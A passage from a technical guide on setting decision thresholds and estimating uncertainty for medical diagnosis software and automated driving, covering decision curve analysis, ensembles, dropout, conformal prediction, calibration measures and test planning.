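Moving from the lower cut-off to the higher one saves about 44,000 readings but misses 111 more cancers that radiologists had caught, or about one for every 400 readings saved. A screening programme should choose the higher cut-off only if it considers that trade acceptable. Even the choice of the lower cut-off depends on Bernstein and colleagues' assumption that radiologists with fewer mammograms to read would find 30% of the cancers they currently overlook in the mammograms they still read. They say the true figure is unknown.

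Another shortcut is to aim for a fixed sensitivity. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes a certified Korean product that reads photographs of the retina. Its thresholds were chosen to reach a sensitivity of 99%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that such targets have no basis in decision theory. Two products can both reach 99% sensitivity while one causes ten times as many needless referrals.

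A better approach is to show clinicians the consequences of different thresholds. In the health system described in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, clinical teams see the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the share of correct alerts at several thresholds before choosing one.

### When people disagree about the costs

Clinicians may never agree on one ratio between the harm of a missed disease and the harm of needless treatment. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that a missed malignancy is 19 times as bad as needless advanced surgery, while a 40% threshold implies that it is only 1.5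 times as bad.

Decision curve analysis makes it possible to evaluate a model without settling the dispute. For each threshold t, one calculates the net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. The last term converts false positives into true positives at the exchange rate that the threshold implies. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, ADNEX with a 10% threshold produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives. Its net benefit was 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9, or about 0.44. Advanced surgery for all the women would have scored about 0.43, and advanced surgery for none would have scored 0. Using the model was therefore worth about 1.4 extra malignancies found per 100 women, with no extra needless surgery.

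A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. ADNEX did better than both defaults at every threshold between 5% and 40%, so clinicians who disagreed about the ratio could still agree to use the model. Sometimes the curves cross within the disputed range. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a hypothetical model for prostate biopsies that is worse than biopsying everyone at thresholds below 2% or 3%. In that case, people have to settle the dispute or restrict the model to patients and doctors with higher thresholds. Standard decision curves also compare only two actions, so the analysis of a system that defers has to include the clinician's decisions as well.

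Beating both defaults doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated. In the test of ADNEX, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model had predicted. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues) recommends considering recalibration whenever it could meaningfully increase the net benefit, even if the model already beats the defaults. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its probabilities improved but its classification accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse, so a requirement based on accuracy would have favoured the original version despite its worse probabilities.

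Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) report in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that machine learning researchers usually evaluate models at a fixed threshold or by their highest-ranked cases. They offer an alternative based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Their version covers only a chosen range of thresholds, such as 5% to 40%, and would suit a buyer who wants a single figure for comparing products.

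### From missed stop signs to a score of 0.90

For vehicles, Hawkins works through an example in his guide to the voluntary ISO/PAS 8800, starting with a safety goal for the whole car and deriving a test score for the software that detects stop signs. The example is useful because he makes explicit both the steps and the places where the derivation fails.

The calculation starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not give the number, so this example assumes 0.001, or one missed sign per million miles. If the car passes 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it may miss at most 1 sign in 100,000.

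The next step is to turn this into a requirement on single camera frames. The software must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres. A 5% miss rate per frame can be acceptable because the car sees each sign in many frames. If it has ten chances to detect the sign and the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion.

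The misses are not independent, because the same fog, glare or overhanging branch can spoil every frame. In the worst case, the software misses every frame on 5% of approaches and no frames on the rest. It still detects signs in 95% of frames, but the car misses 5 signs per 1,000 miles, 5,000 times the permitted number. In a less extreme case, the software misses 1% of frames in clear air and 90% in fog, and fog affects 4.5% of approaches. The overall miss rate is again 5%, and the car still misses all ten frames on about 1.6% of approaches. The requirement should therefore apply to the whole approach to a sign, and the test needs recordings of whole approaches.

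Another weakness of counting frames is that those recorded too late for the car to brake gently count as much as earlier ones. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s². That leaves only 16 metres, or just over a second, in which to detect the sign, which is about ten frames at ten frames a second. The car records roughly 90 more frames as it brakes, when the sign is larger and easier to detect. The software could therefore miss the sign in five of the first ten frames and still meet the 95% requirement.

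Hawkins also sets a limit on false detections. Where there is no stop sign, the software "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean at least three things:

| Possible meaning | What would pass |
|---|---|
| The software must not report a non-existent sign with more than 99% confidence | A false sign in every frame, each with 98% confidence |
| At least 99% of frames without a sign must be free of false detections | 360 false detections an hour, at ten frames a second |
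| The software must not report a false sign in more than 99% of frames | False signs in 98% of frames |

The second meaning is probably intended. Only the first concerns an uncertainty estimate, and it would limit what the software may report without showing how often a 99% detection is right.

The position requirement is that the software must detect signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. This is clear and easy to check, but it doesn't specify how often the software must meet the limit. A single error of 1.3 metres in a million detections would violate the requirement as written. A testable version would require, for instance, that 99% of detections be within 1.2 metres. If the planner uses an interval around the position, the interval needs its own coverage requirement.

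Finally, Hawkins combines the three requirements into a single requirement that the detector's mean average precision be at least 0.90. Mean average precision is the average precision described earlier, averaged over the types of object. It also depends on how well each predicted box overlaps the true one. Hawkins notes that the manufacturer has to justify why 0.90 is enough to satisfy the three original requirements. It isn't enough for the first, which required the detector to find 95% of stop signs. A detector that finds exactly 90% of them and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes.

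Average precision doesn't measure calibration, so a supplier could also meet the 0.90 requirement with confidence scores that are useless for deciding when to slow down.

In Hawkins's example, the chosen model reaches 0.90 in fog only up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. He suggests that the developers might have to renegotiate the requirement so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need to recognise when the fog is too thick, and could use an uncertainty estimate to do so.

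### Rewriting the requirement as a limit on unflagged errors

The use case already has a place for a warning. Before the detector runs, the software can reject an image that is too dark or noisy, and this could put the car into a safe state. A better requirement would combine the warning with the detection:

*On fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches to a stop sign on its planned path shall the car reach the last point for gentle braking without having either detected the sign, within 1.2 metres of its true position, or flagged its view as unreliable and begun to slow down.*

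The flag has to describe the whole view, because a sign the car misses has no confidence score. Slowing down gives the car more time to find the sign. At 30 km/h it needs only 23 metres to stop gently, so it can start braking much closer to the sign.

This wording also determines how reliable the flag has to be. If fog or glare spoils every frame on 5% of approaches, the flag may fail on at most 1 in 5,000 of those approaches, since 5% of 1 in 5,000 is 1 in 100,000. If the flag can't meet this demanding target, the manufacturer could add a map of known stop signs or keep the car off the road in thick fog.

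A car could satisfy the requirement by flagging every view and driving very slowly everywhere. The manufacturer therefore needs a second limit on how often the car slows down needlessly, for example once per 1,000 miles, and a third on how often it detects stop signs that aren't there. Medical software needs similar protection against deferring too many patients. In the mole example, the 0.25 penalty for deferring provides this protection, because a system that defers every patient gets a higher total penalty than one that safely clears low-risk patients.

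### A template

A testable requirement has six parts: the population, the decision, the quantity to measure, the threshold, the confidence level and the action to take if the system exceeds the limit. The confidence level is easy to forget. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone choosing between two models should generally take the one with the higher net benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. That is reasonable when one of them has to be chosen, but a manufacturer claiming that a product is safe enough also has to allow for sampling error. To show that a system meets the limits below, even a test with no errors would have to cover about 230 cleared patients or 300,000 approaches.

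The requirement also needs to state from the start what action to take if the product fails to meet it. Otherwise, people will have to choose the action when they already have reasons to keep the product running.

| Part | Diagnosis | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with a suspicious mole at the hospitals that will use the software, photographed with the cameras it supports | Approaches to stop signs on the planned path, in the mix of weather, light and speeds within the operational design domain |
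| Decision | Clear the patient without a dermatologist's review | Continue without slowing down |
| Quantity | Share of cleared patients who turn out to have melanoma within a year, for all of them and for those with scores just below the cut-off | Share of approaches with an unflagged miss, in total and in fog, rain, glare and darkness |
| Threshold | 1.3%, from a deferral cost of 0.25 and a missed-melanoma cost of 19 | 1 in 100,000, from one missed sign per million miles and 100 signs per 1,000 miles |
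| Confidence level | The 95% upper confidence limit is below 1.3% in both groups | The 95% upper confidence limit on the total is below 1 in 100,000 |
| Action if the system exceeds the limit | Send every patient to a dermatologist until the developer has recalibrated the software and tested it again | Exclude the conditions that cause the misses, or stop automated driving, until the manufacturer has corrected the system and tested it again |

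## Choosing a method and computing the estimate

After setting a limit on unflagged errors, a developer still has to choose how to compute the flag. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on medical imaging, compares the available methods on four criteria, and no method is best on all of them: how much computation they need, how much they change existing software, the quality of their estimates and the strength of any guarantee.

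Much of the evidence comes from two comparisons. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods on more than 242,000 retinal photographs covering three eye diseases. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) compares four methods on street scenes, where a model labels every pixel with a category such as road, person or car.

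### Softmax probabilities and temperature scaling

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score z for each answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

p(answer c) = exp(z_c / T) / sum of exp(z_k / T) over all answers k

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a model gives "pneumonia" a score of 3 and "no pneumonia" a score of 0. The probability of pneumonia is 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. Neural networks are often overconfident, so raising the temperature tends to help. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest average −log p(true answer) on cases the model did not see in training. In use, this adds one division per answer.

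Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. The probabilities capture ambiguity that the model has learned to recognise, such as a faint shadow that turned out to be pneumonia in half of the training cases. They capture epistemic uncertainty much less well. A network can give a high score for pneumonia to an X-ray of a knee, and dividing every score by the same temperature T won't reveal the mistake.

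A single number also can't correct every kind of miscalibration. When there are two possible answers, a probability of 50% stays at 50% whatever the temperature. In one of the networks Jebeli and colleagues tested, the probabilities for macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for diabetic eye disease. A likely cause is that training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which raises the estimated risk of a rare disease for everyone. Correcting this requires shifting the score as well as scaling it (new score = a × old score + b), with a and b fitted on held-out cases. A training method designed to improve calibration on ordinary photographs was no substitute, because it gave worse calibration for all three eye diseases.

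### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five or ten, that developers train separately from different random starting points. Each network processes the same image. The average of their probabilities is the prediction, and the standard deviation or the entropy formula given earlier measures their disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration, reports that deep ensembles clearly outperformed Monte Carlo dropout, the main alternative that needs less computation, on unfamiliar inputs.

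Disagreement captures only epistemic uncertainty, so it is zero when all the networks give a tumour a 50% chance of being malignant. This may be why the standard deviation was worse than plain softmax at identifying likely errors in all nine combinations of disease and model that Jebeli and colleagues tested. For glaucoma, one system could decide 44% of photographs at a 5% error rate when it selected them by softmax, but only 17.5% when it selected them by standard deviation. The five members also shared one frozen network and differed only in their final layer, which limited how much their predictions could vary, so five complete networks might have done better.

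Landgraf and colleagues had more success with an ensemble whose members share some of their parts. A single encoder extracts features from the image, and ten decoders each turn those features into pixel labels. They flagged every pixel whose uncertainty was above the median for its image. This caught 92% of wrongly labelled pixels with the ensemble and 76% with the plain model. Random scores would have caught about 50%.

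Networks trained on the same data can also share a mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes an ensemble of ten networks that predict the results of simulated crashes on a bumper beam. Their intervals contained the simulated result less than half as often as intended, because disagreement between networks doesn't reveal an error they all make. The test involved only one component and two design variables, so it doesn't show how often ensembles fail this badly.

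### Monte Carlo dropout and altered images

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in a network. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during use. The software runs the same image through the network M times, with different units switched off each time, and then calculates

average = (p₁ + … + p_M) / M

variance = sum of (p_m − average)² / (M − 1)

A high variance suggests epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies the same idea to the positions along a vehicle's predicted path, which gives a region of likely positions for each future moment.

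Monte Carlo dropout needs no new training if the network already has dropout layers. But *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the method often underestimates epistemic uncertainty and is sensitive to the share of units switched off. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that results improve little beyond 20 to 30 runs, and that the method tends to mark large areas as slightly uncertain instead of locating the error.

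An uncertainty value means little by itself because its size depends on the method. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025), average epistemic uncertainty was 0.013 with an ensemble and 0.002 with dropout. A developer who switches between them has to set the threshold again. Ensembles may also give more useful estimates. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the correlation between its uncertainty-weighted test on recorded data and actual driving performance rose from 0.69 to 0.80 when an ensemble replaced dropout.

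Test-time augmentation alters the image instead of the network. The software makes several copies, for example by flipping, cropping or brightening the original, and measures how much the predictions vary. In the retinal study, its effect depended on the disease and the network:

- For macular degeneration, it raised the share of photographs that a general-purpose network could decide at a 5% error rate from 5% to 57%.
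- For diabetic eye disease, it made the same network worse at identifying likely errors. No method allowed any network to decide more than 6% of these photographs at a 5% error rate.
- With a network pre-trained on retinal photographs, averaging over the copies reduced the AUC for macular degeneration from 0.88 to 0.81.

The alterations must not change the correct answer. Flipping a street scene vertically puts the road where the sky should be, and Landgraf and colleagues note that their vertical flips may exaggerate the uncertainty.

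### Estimates from a single run

Evidential networks try to separate ambiguity from ignorance in one run. For each of C possible answers, the network produces an amount of evidence e that cannot be negative. The software then calculates

S = sum of (e_c + 1) over all answers

p(answer c) = (e_c + 1) / S

u = C / S

where u is the overall uncertainty. With two possible answers, the results might be:

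| Evidence for a pedestrian | Evidence for a cyclist | Probability of a pedestrian | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 95% | 0.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |

In the second row, the network's training data included many similar shapes, half of them cyclists, while in the third it included nothing similar. Softmax would show 50% in both cases.

Training labels give the right answer but not the right amount of evidence, which is a problem for evidential networks. In Landgraf and colleagues' test on ordinary street scenes, the evidential network flagged only 51% of wrongly labelled pixels, about as many as a random score would. It also had the worst calibration of all the methods.

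Distance-aware methods measure how far a case lies from the training data. The network reduces an image to a list of features h, and the software compares them with the average μ_c and spread Σ_c of the features for each class:

distance² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

With a single feature, this is the square of the number of standard deviations from the class average. If cars have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an object with a value of 18 is four standard deviations away, which gives 16. The method fails if the network gives unfamiliar objects familiar features. For instance, a network that recognises lorries by their wheels and ignores which way up they are would give an overturned lorry similar features to an upright one. Some designs restrict the network during training so that very different images also have very different features.

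The Laplace approximation estimates how much the network's weights could change while still fitting the training data. It treats the plausible weights as a bell curve around the trained values, which is narrow where a small change would make the fit much worse. Developers often apply it only to the last layer to save computing. For two answers, if z is the difference between their scores and v is the variance in z that results from the uncertain weights, the probability is roughly

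p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / √(1 + πv/8)))

With z = 3, the probability is 95% if v is 0 and 79% if v is 10. The approximation covers only solutions close to the trained one. If it covers only the last layer, it also misses errors in the features that the earlier layers produce.

Neither comparison tested a distance-aware method or the Laplace approximation, so a developer who chooses one of these for its speed has to supply their own evidence for it. Another single-run option is to train a small second network to predict the size of the first network's error, which *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses as a baseline.

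### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input's score for unfamiliarity is above a threshold. The score can be the distance described above, or one based on the raw scores before softmax:

energy = −log(sum of exp(z_k) over all answers k)

Raw scores of 10 and 7 give the same softmax probabilities, 95% and 5%, as scores of 1 and −2. But the first pair has an energy of about −10, and the second about −1. Unfamiliar images often produce low raw scores and therefore high energy, although this isn't guaranteed.

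*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends setting the threshold by scoring a clean set of ordinary inputs. With 999 inputs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. On average, at most 1% of new ordinary inputs will then trigger an alarm. At ten frames a second, that could again mean 360 false alarms an hour.

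The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector can satisfy it and still miss every overturned lorry. A score for a whole frame may also barely change when the unfamiliar object fills only a few pixels, and a model can still misdiagnose an X-ray that looks familiar. Detectors can therefore supplement the other methods but can't replace them.

### What fits into a car's time budget

Landgraf and colleagues timed their methods on an Nvidia A100, a processor for data centres. A car's computer would give different times, but the ratios allow a first estimate. The fourth column below assumes that the plain model takes 30 milliseconds in the car:

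| Method | Time on the A100 | Multiple of the plain model | Estimated time in the car | Wrong pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 59 ms | 1 | 30 ms | 76% |
| Evidential network | 73 ms | 1.3 | 38 ms | 51% |
| Test-time augmentation | 203 ms | 3.5 | 104 ms | 81% |
| Ten decoders on one encoder | 315 ms | 5.4 | 162 ms | 92% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten runs | 656 ms | 11.2 | 336 ms | 80% |

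At ten frames a second, the car has 100 milliseconds to process each frame. Only the first two methods are fast enough, and the evidential network flagged errors no better than chance. An ensemble of five complete networks, run one after another, would take about 150 milliseconds. The shared design might take about 90 milliseconds with five decoders instead of ten, but the developer would have to check how many errors it still flagged.

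Running the copies in parallel can save most of the time. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Mercedes-Benz, tested a detector whose confidence scores covered an object's type but not its position. The researchers timed only the decoder, on a workstation graphics card. One run took 10.7 milliseconds, five parallel dropout runs took 18.4, and an ensemble of five separate decoders run in sequence took 53.4. Combining dropout with the 2026 study's own method also took 18.4 milliseconds and did better than the ensemble on a combined score for accuracy and uncertainty, though the ensemble was better calibrated. Parallel runs need spare processing capacity, which a busy vehicle computer may not have.

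Temperature scaling adds almost no time to a prediction, and distance scores and last-layer Laplace estimates usually add little. A car can run a slower method on every tenth frame, or engineers can run it later on recorded data to find gaps in the training set. In a clinic, even a delay of 656 milliseconds rarely matters.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Angelopoulos and Bates describe the most widely used version of conformal prediction:

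1. Set aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Choose an error rate α, such as 10%.
3. Give each of these calibration cases a score that is high when the model is badly wrong. A simple choice is s = 1 − the probability the model gave to the true answer.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off q is the kth smallest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
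5. For a new case, calculate the score that each possible answer would have if it were true. The prediction set contains every answer with a score of q or less.

With 999 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For example, if the model gives a dark patch of skin a 65% probability of being a benign mole, 30% of being a melanoma and 5% of being a wart, the set is {benign mole, melanoma}.

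The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 900. In general, average coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), here 90% and 90.1% (the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal). The model's probabilities need not be calibrated. A poor model gets the same coverage but larger sets.

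That average is over all the calibration samples a hospital might have collected, but the hospital has only one. With 999 cases, coverage varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, so it will usually be between 88% and 92%. The standard deviation would be about 3 points with 99 cases.

The cases also have to be interchangeable. A thousand frames from one drive do not count as a thousand cases, because neighbouring frames show the same objects in the same weather.

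For a distance, the score can be the size of the error. If the 900th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.8 metres. That interval is probably too wide for a car 10 metres away and too narrow for one 100 metres away. Dividing each error by the model's estimate of its standard deviation solves much of the problem, because the interval then widens where the estimated standard deviation is larger.

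Jebeli and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage and measured between about 86% and 95% across their diseases and models. Each model had only two possible answers, healthy or diseased, so a set containing both was always right but gave the doctor no information. They did not systematically measure how often their models produced such sets. Anyone who reports coverage should also report the size of the sets.

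### Coverage for each disease and each group

Prediction sets can have high average coverage and still miss the disease in every patient who has it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. If the sets include the correct diagnosis for 900 of the 950 healthy patients but omit the disease for all 50 ill patients, coverage is still 90%.

Class-conditional conformal prediction prevents this by calculating a separate cut-off for each true answer, in this case one from diseased calibration cases and another from healthy ones. A new patient's set includes "diseased" if that answer's score is below the diseased cut-off, and "healthy" if that answer's score is below the healthy cut-off. On average, at least 90% of ill patients then get a set that includes "diseased".

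Setting a separate cut-off for patients with the disease requires more calibration data or produces larger sets. A sample of 999 patients would contain only about 50 with the disease. The cut-off would be the 46th smallest of their scores, and the standard deviation of coverage would be about 4 percentage points, instead of 0.9 with all 999 patients. With fewer than nine diseased cases, a 90% guarantee would require including the disease in every set.

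*Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2025) points out that calibrating each class separately also helps when the proportions of the classes change. But the chance that a patient with the set {healthy} is ill still changes. If 5 of the 50 ill patients and 695 of the 950 healthy ones get this set, 0.7% of those 700 people are ill. At the same rates, in a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, about 5.5% of the people who get this set would be ill. A hospital with a limit on missed disease among cleared patients, such as the 1.3% in the mole example, therefore has to check directly that it meets that limit.

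Group-conditional conformal prediction uses a separate cut-off for each group that the system can recognise in advance, such as children and adults, or day and night. It guarantees average coverage within each group if each has enough calibration cases.

No useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about the data, so dividing patients into ever smaller groups cannot provide that guarantee. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved this, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Where features vary continuously, a method with such a guarantee would have to give intervals of infinite average length for almost everyone. No finite sample contains enough people exactly like the next patient to rule out that they respond differently from people who are only similar.

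Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population. They proved that this is hardly any easier, since a method that achieves it gives intervals essentially as wide as those with 99.5% coverage overall. The intervals have to be this wide because the 0.5% of cases they miss could all fall in one group that makes up 10% of the population, where they would be 5% of the cases. Useful guarantees are possible only for a limited collection of groups, such as patients within a certain distance of each other on chosen measurements. The developer has to choose these groups, and a claim of "95% coverage for this patient" needs either assumptions or a named group.

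### Controlling errors other than missed coverage

Sometimes the important error is not an answer missing from a set. Software that outlines tumours might need to limit the average share of tumour pixels it misses. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the guarantee to such losses. The developer lowers the probability at which a pixel counts as tumour until the average loss on n calibration cases is no more than

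α − (1 − α) / n

for a loss between 0 and 1. With 1,000 cases and a 10% limit, the target is 9.91%. On average, the software will then miss no more than 10% of the tumour pixels in a new image.

This works because lowering the threshold can only reduce the share missed. In contrast, the error rate among the cases an AI decides itself can rise when the threshold is made stricter. Suppose the AI decides 100 cases and gets 5 wrong. If a stricter threshold removes 20 correct cases and no errors, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) notes that the standard guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly.

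He proves a replacement that depends on how stable the threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ordered list of confidence scores when one case is left out. The accuracy among accepted cases is then at least

1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × (average K) / (n + 1)

With α = 5%, 999 calibration cases and an average K of 3, the guaranteed accuracy is about 94.4% instead of 95%. This guarantee is closer to what a hospital needs when the software clears patients, but it is still an average over all accepted cases.

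### Language models

A language model that writes a diagnosis in free text has no fixed list of answers to divide probability among. Developers commonly estimate its uncertainty in three ways.

Asking the model for a percentage takes the least computation, because it adds only a few words to the answer. Testers can compare the percentages with outcomes, as they would any other probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, so "90%" may reflect how people usually write about a disease more than how often the model is right.

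Another is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. Simple counting treats different wordings as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping answers with the same meaning, usually with the help of another language model, and then calculating

semantic entropy = −sum of p(group) × log₂ p(group)

Suppose you ask a model ten times to diagnose a patient with chest pain. It answers "heart attack" five times, "myocardial infarction" four times and "pulmonary embolism" once. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.36 bits. The first two terms mean the same thing, so grouping the answers by meaning gives a semantic entropy of only 0.47 bits.

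Like the bumper-beam ensemble, the model can be consistently wrong. If it gives the same wrong diagnosis ten times, the entropy is zero. The method also takes about ten times as much computation to run, plus what is needed to compare the answers. And the entropy can be high when the model sensibly lists several possible diagnoses, which wrongly suggests that it is confused.

Models also differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. According to its page *All evaluations*, the main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, rather than refusals, among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In a 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's list, the lowest rate was 1%, for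 MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and the next lowest were 12% and 13%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but appears to guess far more often. At maximum effort it answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a main score of 43. If that score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70%.

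But a low rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that refuses every question would score 0%. The test is also not medical, so a hospital should repeat it with its own kinds of questions and count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

### Matching methods to needs

Developers should start with calibrated softmax probabilities and add a method that needs more computation only if it catches more of the errors that matter. They should also try more than one method. For example, *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) compared dropout, an ensemble and a combination of the two on brain tumours to check whether the usefulness of the uncertainty estimates depended on the method.

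| Need | Diagnosis | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each answer | Softmax, corrected on local patients by temperature or by a stretch and shift | The same, corrected on recordings from many drives and checked on the car's chip |
| A set or interval with stated coverage | Class-conditional conformal prediction, so that ill patients have their own guarantee | Conformal intervals for distance, with separate cut-offs for conditions such as day and night |
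| A warning about gaps in training | An ensemble of complete networks, since time is rarely short | A few decoders on a shared encoder, or parallel dropout, if they fit the time budget. Otherwise a tested distance score |
| A warning about unsuitable inputs | A distance or energy score, with a threshold set on ordinary scans | The same for camera frames, plus a second sensor for objects the camera misses |
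| A limit on errors among the cases the AI decides | Risk control with Angelopoulos's correction, checked separately for cases near the threshold | The same calculation on whole encounters, such as approaches to a stop sign, instead of single frames |
| Uncertainty in free text | Semantic entropy, tested on medical questions, with refusals counted separately | Repeated answers are too slow for controlling the car, but engineers can use them when reviewing recordings |

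## Testing the estimate before and after release

A method that gives good estimates in one study can give bad ones in another product, so developers have to test the version they plan to sell. They should write the test plan before anyone sees the results:

1. Freeze the software, including its thresholds and any correction to its probabilities. The FDA's draft guidance recommends recording which version each patient's result came from and explaining any differences between the version tested and the version released.
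2. Use separate cases to train the model, to fit the correction and thresholds, and to test the result. No patient or drive should appear in more than one of these sets. The FDA also recommends hiding the test data from the developers, so that they can't adjust the model to suit it.
3. Choose what to count, such as patients or approaches to a stop sign.
4. Choose the measures, subgroups and pass marks, and work out how many cases the test needs.
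5. Repeat the test on data from other hospitals, scanners, cities and weather.
6. Decide what to monitor after release, how to find out the truth, and what result would trigger action.

A developer who changes the software after a failed test needs new test cases. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, suggest raising a car's confidence threshold, for example from 0.80 to 0.85, until the measured risk is low enough. But if the developer reuses the same scenarios for each test, the car may eventually pass by luck.

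### Three measures of probabilities

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into bins by their predicted probability and compares each bin's average probability with what happened:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − average probability|

The Brier score, introduced earlier, averages the squared differences between probabilities and outcomes. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln p(true answer), the same quantity that developers minimise in temperature scaling. Lower is better for all three. The ten invented patients used earlier to explain calibration give these results:

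| | Model A (30% for everyone) | Model B (99% or 1%) | Model C (75% or 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.098 | 0.075 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Model A has a perfect ECE although it can't tell one patient from another. It ranks last on the other two measures because they depend on both calibration and how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones. A poor score on either measure doesn't show whether the problem is calibration or separation.

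The Brier score is also insensitive to rare diseases. If 1% of patients are ill, a model that gives everyone a 0% probability of illness scores 0.0100, and one that gives everyone the correct average of 1% scores 0.0099. The negative log-likelihood of the first model is infinite, because it gave illness a probability of zero and some patients were ill. However, the negative log-likelihood is also sensitive to labeling errors. If a clerk records the wrong diagnosis for one patient, and the model gave that diagnosis a probability of 0.01%, the penalty is as large as the combined penalty for about 900 correct predictions made at 99%.

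ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60% probability and 80 of them are ill, and gives another 100 patients an 80% probability and 60 of them are ill. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the average probability and the observed frequency are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 20 percentage points.

Too many bins can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 patients probabilities close to 80%, chance alone produces an ECE of about 3 percentage points with ten bins of 100 patients, and about 10 points with 100 bins of ten. Developers should therefore report their bins and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get with them, which they can find by simulation.

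The bins also need to suit the decision. In the mole example, the software clears patients below 1.3%, so a bin from 0% to 10% would mix patients it should clear with patients it should defer. The most common version of ECE uses only the probability of the model's most likely answer, which for most moles is "benign".

### Good averages and bad subgroups

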